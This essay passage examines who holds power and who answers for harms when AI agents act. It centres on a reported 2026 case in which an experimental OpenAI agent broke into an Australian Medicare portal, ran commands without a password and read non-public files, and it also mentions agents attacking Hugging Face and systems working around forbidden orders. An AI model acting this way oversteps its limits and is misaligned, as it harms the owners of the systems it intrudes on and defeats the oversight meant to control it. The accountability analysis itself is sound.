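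Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to understand. Increases in these measures could show that most people were losing influence, but not whether the power was going to a small elite, to AI systems or to nobody. Telling these possibilities apart requires finding out what would change the results.

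| Outcome | What would change the results | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Human winner | New orders from the people in charge | Particular people get costly wishes carried out, even against the market |
| AI holder | Different goals for the AI systems | Leaders forbid something, and the systems reach the same result by another route; resources go to uses that no owner asked for |
| No holder | New rules that bind everyone at once | Leaders who hold back lose their position, and their successors do what the leaders refused to do |

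Each sign can mislead. Leaders have a motive to say that competition leaves them no choice, just as the loan officer had a reason to say there was nothing she could do. Better evidence is what happens when one of them does hold back, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An owner's apparent success can mislead too, because a system with its own aims might satisfy the owner for years while both sets of aims required the same actions.

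A few people might also gain nearly all the power and later lose it to their AI systems or to competition among themselves. In the early years, the owners would grow richer and more influential however things ended. Their profits would therefore be weaker evidence of who was in control than what happened when they gave an order that cost them a lot of money, such as closing a profitable AI-run division. If the systems obeyed and the owners kept their position afterwards, the owners would still hold power. If the systems found a way around the order, that would suggest the AI held power. If the systems obeyed but a rival took over the market and carried on as before, that would suggest nobody was in control.

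## Who answers for what AI systems do

The law has long treated having power and having to answer for its use as separate things, so a company may have to answer for what its AI systems do even if it can no longer control them. Some people reject the holder view mainly because they expect companies to use it as an excuse. A company could argue that it is not to blame because it couldn't have stopped its systems, and that there is little point in blaming a machine.

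### Blame, liability and accountability

When philosophers discuss *moral responsibility* in connection with AI, they mostly mean deserving blame. They usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow.

*Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or undergo a penalty. People who deserve blame for a harm are often liable for it too, but a company may have to pay for an accident that even a careful company could not have prevented.

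The political scientist Mark Bovens, in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), defined *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister may have to explain an official's mistake to parliament even if she knew nothing about it and owes nobody any money. A bank robber who has fled abroad deserves blame and is liable for what he took, but he is not accountable in practice while no forum can reach him.

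A parent who wrongly loses her benefits may want her money back, an explanation, and someone to blame, but she may get one without the others.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article about machines that go on learning after people put them to use. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Combined, their arguments run roughly as follows:

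1. People are morally responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some systems learn or choose how to act in ways that the people who build, deploy and use them can neither foresee nor control.
3. Therefore those people are not responsible for some of what the systems do.
4. The systems are not responsible either, because they are not moral agents.
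5. Some of the results are serious harms that seem to call for blame.
6. Therefore some harms seem to call for blame although nobody deserves it.

Matthias focused on foresight and control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will respond, but a learning machine's responses depend partly on the inputs it receives later, so its maker becomes less and less able to predict them. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and did not believe traditional ideas of responsibility could fill the gap this leaves.

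Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and they can't control the choices of a system built to choose for itself. The commander sent it on the mission, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him for a target he did not choose. He also thinks it makes no sense to punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. He believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

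### Doubts about the gap

People can be responsible for harm they could not prevent at the time because of what they chose to do beforehand. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road, but she deserves blame because she chose to drive. Managers at a benefits agency make a similar choice when they give an AI agent a savings target and assign no one to review its decisions, even if they cannot later stop it from suspending a particular person's benefits.

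People can also foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the details. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite or when, but he knows enough to keep it on a lead. Similarly, a developer who knows that its agents sometimes get around obstacles in forbidden ways can expect them to do so somewhere, even if it can't predict where.

Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) denies that the gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding reasons, or imposing sanctions to improve future behaviour, and that people could sensibly direct some of these practices even at machines. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no form of responsibility remains when blame fails. It is less convincing as a reply to Sparrow, because retraining the aircraft would still leave the soldiers' families not knowing who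 deserves blame for the deaths.

In "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps" (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. Some fear that people will take less care if nobody can be blamed. Königs doubts that either this worry or the one about just war justifies concern about the gaps. The law can partly address the first worry, since it can make a company pay without proof that anyone deserves blame.

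Nobody will deserve blame for some of the harms that remain. Suppose an agency has taken every reasonable precaution, and its system still wrongly stops one payment in a million. If it handles three million payments a year, about three parents a year will lose their money. Vaccines similarly cause rare injuries, and the United States has run a compensation programme for these since 1988. Claimants do not have to show that anybody was at fault.

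Companies will be tempted to describe other cases this way. But showing that there is a real gap requires showing both that no one controlled the harmful act and that no one could reasonably have prevented it by testing the system, restricting it or keeping it out of use. The problem of many hands makes this hard to establish, because each organisation may know only what it did.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

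Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.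 They charged Vasquez the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserves some blame, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she had no say in how the software worked, whether automatic emergency braking was on, or Uber's decision to have one person monitor an automated car for hours, a task people are known to do badly. Someone can therefore be a moral crumple zone and still deserve part of the blame.

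A caseworker who approves suspensions at six minutes a file risks being blamed for errors she had little chance to catch. If a suspension turns out to be wrong, her managers can point out that a human approved it. A fair investigator would compare the blame each person gets with what that person could have changed.

### Power without blame, and liability without control

A man who takes a woman hostage during a psychotic episode has great power over her, but he may deserve no blame if he could not understand what he was doing. Sparrow makes a related comparison with child soldiers, who can kill and decide whom to shoot but are not fully responsible. An AI system could likewise pass Lazar's test for power without deserving blame, because deserving blame requires at least some ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. The holder view therefore does not imply that any AI system deserves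 blame.

People can also be liable for what they did not control. In England, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable if it injures someone, however carefully he kept it. Manufacturers in many countries must pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even acts the employer had forbidden. The usual reasons are that these parties profit from the risk, are well placed to reduce it, and can insure against it.

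Employees are the most useful comparison for AI. When an employee harms someone in the course of her work, her employer can owe the victim compensation even though she has a mind of her own, could have acted otherwise, and may have defied her instructions. Similarly, if an AI system had power of its own, that would not excuse its owner.

One party can have more responsibility, or more power, without another having less. A court can find an employee and an employer each liable for the whole of a $10,000 loss, though the victim can collect only $10,000 in total. Saying that an AI system did something itself therefore does not reduce its developer's responsibility.

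Employers' liability has a limit. A delivery company must pay if its driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but usually not if the driver robs a shop on a day off. It is unclear where the limit would lie for an AI agent that broke into a computer while doing research. An AI agent is never off duty, which is a reason to set the limit in victims' favor.

### The excuse in court and in legislation

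In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy, explained on another page of the website, did not allow applications after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

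The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong answers about fares is an easy case. But the tribunal didn't need to decide how independent the chatbot was, because a company must take care over what it tells its customers, whether it uses a person or a machine to tell them.

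California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault.

Foresight will probably matter most. ImmuniWeb's *OpenAI breach puts every AI agent deployer on notice* quotes the security expert Ilia Kolochenko calling powerful language models "unpredictable by design and thus virtually uncontrollable by humans". He sells security services, so he may be exaggerating. In Matthias's argument, such unpredictability would help clear the developer. Kolochenko draws the opposite conclusion, that using these models for security tests could lead to very expensive lawsuits. A company that knows it cannot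 predict a system has a strong reason to limit what the system can access.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does not require a victim to prove fault. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. Manufacturers remain liable for some defects that arise later if they still control the product through updates. These rules come close to directly answering Matthias's argument that makers lose responsibility for their machines as the machines learn. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

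The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not help a parent whose only loss was a suspended payment. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of AI cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses the product directive does not cover therefore depend on national law.

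Several American states have denied that AI can be a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill would also prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and would hold people responsible for harm. Supporters of such laws fear that a company could set up an AI "person" with no money and leave victims to sue it. Legalwise Seminars' *Should AI be Recognised as a Legal Person?* points out that corporations, the usual precedent, always have identifiable people behind them and usually have assets or insurance.

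The same article reports that the Law Commission in Britain noted "liability gaps" in a July 2025 discussion paper and raised the possibility of personhood for some AI systems. If the law required such systems to carry insurance, their victims would at least have someone to pay them. Either policy settles whom people can sue, but not who controls the system. The Albanian court's ruling similarly left open who will decide on tenders.

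### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin-condition medicines in communities in the state of Victoria.

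The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files, retrieved non-public statistics and wrote at least one file of its own.

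Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The following dates, in Australian time, come from that article and other reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
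| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

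Nobody noticed the breach for 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before writing to anyone in Australia. The government was responsible for the further two-week delay before the public heard.

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public apology at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Whatever the reason for the difference, Services Australia was relying on the first account when deciding how urgently to act.

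This case comes close to meeting Lazar's test but doesn't clearly meet it. The agent had alternatives, since it tried another website when one blocked it, and nobody could have stopped it in time. But it had no obvious power over patients, because the portal contained only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle people's claims. OpenAI also found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. The agent did have some power over Services Australia, whose server it could command, though it used that power mainly to look for an answer about skin medicines.

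Even if the agent held that power by itself for a few hours, OpenAI had set the task, allowed the internet access and left out safeguards. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have ruled out this exercise, which was meant to teach the model to research public information, but OpenAI could have limited which websites the agent could reach or watched it while it worked. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring, which suggests it could have done more before.

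### OpenAI before parliament

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Anthropic representatives, appearing by video link, said they had searched for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none.

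Kwon conceded that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He said the company had wanted to establish the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation", so they contacted technical people, not ministers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

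OpenAI explained itself, and the committee questioned and criticised it, but consequences, the other element of Bovens's definition, were mostly missing. OpenAI suffered bad publicity and promised to help the affected agencies. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, though no court has ruled on this. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law.

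Even OpenAI's explanation was voluntary. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged they could choose whether to notify the government, and that both would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but did not publish the review. It plans a new AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that several recommendations commit the government only to "consider" a reform, including mandatory reporting within a set time. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the parliamentary committee's final report, which came later and made 46 recommendations, none of them yet law. One recommendation would place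 outside evaluators inside AI laboratories with much the same access as employees.

A duty to report is hard to enforce when only the company knows what happened. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million in penalties, and the government has a 5 per cent chance of discovering it without a report. Silence costs the company $0.5 million on average, and reporting costs it $10 million. At those odds, reporting becomes cheaper only if the government adds more than $190 million to the penalty for hiding a breach. The added penalty could be smaller if the government made discovery more likely.

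The committee prefers to make it less risky for companies to be honest. Regulators could not penalise a company using what it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. This gives up some accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company could explain a serious failure and face no penalty. In return, the public would be more likely to hear of failures that might otherwise stay hidden, as this one could have.

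### Which way of talking protects companies

People who object to describing AI as having power of its own often say that doing so lets companies escape responsibility. In a GovTech article about the attack on Hugging Face, Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, points out that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. In the same article, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru accuses companies of turning bad practices into marketing material. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warns against using "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility away from institutions.

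Chowdhury is right that a person always starts the agent, but that person may not be able to control it afterward. Someone who lights a fire in a dry forest soon loses control of it but is still responsible for the damage.

Those who emphasise the loss of control object that calling an agent a tool hides a real danger. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes the lawyer Everett Lupton as saying that nobody can keep track of every action an advanced agent takes. Regulators who believed that an agent only does what it is told would look for a bad instruction, but OpenAI's agent had been given a harmless one. A rule against telling AI agents to hack government websites would not have prevented the breach, whereas limits on the agent's access might have.

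The blogger outsideshot argues in *capability is not culpability* that the agent had the capability to carry out the Hugging Face attack and that whoever wrote the prompt is culpable. The distinction is useful, but the prompt's author is the wrong person to blame in the Medicare case. The employee who asked about skin medicines may have had no say over the agent's safeguards or internet access, so blaming them would create another moral crumple zone.

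The Medicare case gives little support to the idea that talk of rogue AI necessarily protects companies. The Australian government wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites, and the same ministers are now considering new criminal offences for companies that build such agents. A company can excuse itself at least as well by describing an accident with a tool as by blaming a disobedient machine. OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", and Kwon told the committee that agents can be used "in an accidental way".

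Whether either excuse works in law depends mainly on what the other side has to prove.

| What the other side must prove | "The AI acted on its own" | "It was an accident with a tool" |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody intended the harmful act | Helps the company | Helps the company |
| The company failed to take reasonable care | Helps little, and not at all if it knew of the risk | Helps only if it was careful |
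| The product was defective and caused the harm | Does not help | Does not help |

Crimes such as breaking into a computer usually require intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent cannot have either in law, because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the intention or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Treating AI as an instrument would not make this easier, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach.

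The review's suggested "failure to prevent" offence would avoid the difficulty. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, even without its managers' knowledge, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to decide whether the briber was the company's instrument or had escaped its control.

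Some duties of this sort already exist. Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, argued in a 2026 lecture that slow regulation does not excuse company directors (reported in Neilson, 2026, *AI regulation lag no excuse for director’s failures, Chief Justice says*). The law firm Lander & Rogers summarises his view as saying that directors' existing duties apply to every decision involving AI. Directors who deploy an agent without asking what it could access may therefore already be answerable, at least to their own company.

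Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun fits the holder view just as well as the instrument view it may seem to suggest. If a man leaves a loaded gun where a small child can reach it, the child may have the power to kill without deserving blame, and the man will have to explain why he left it there.
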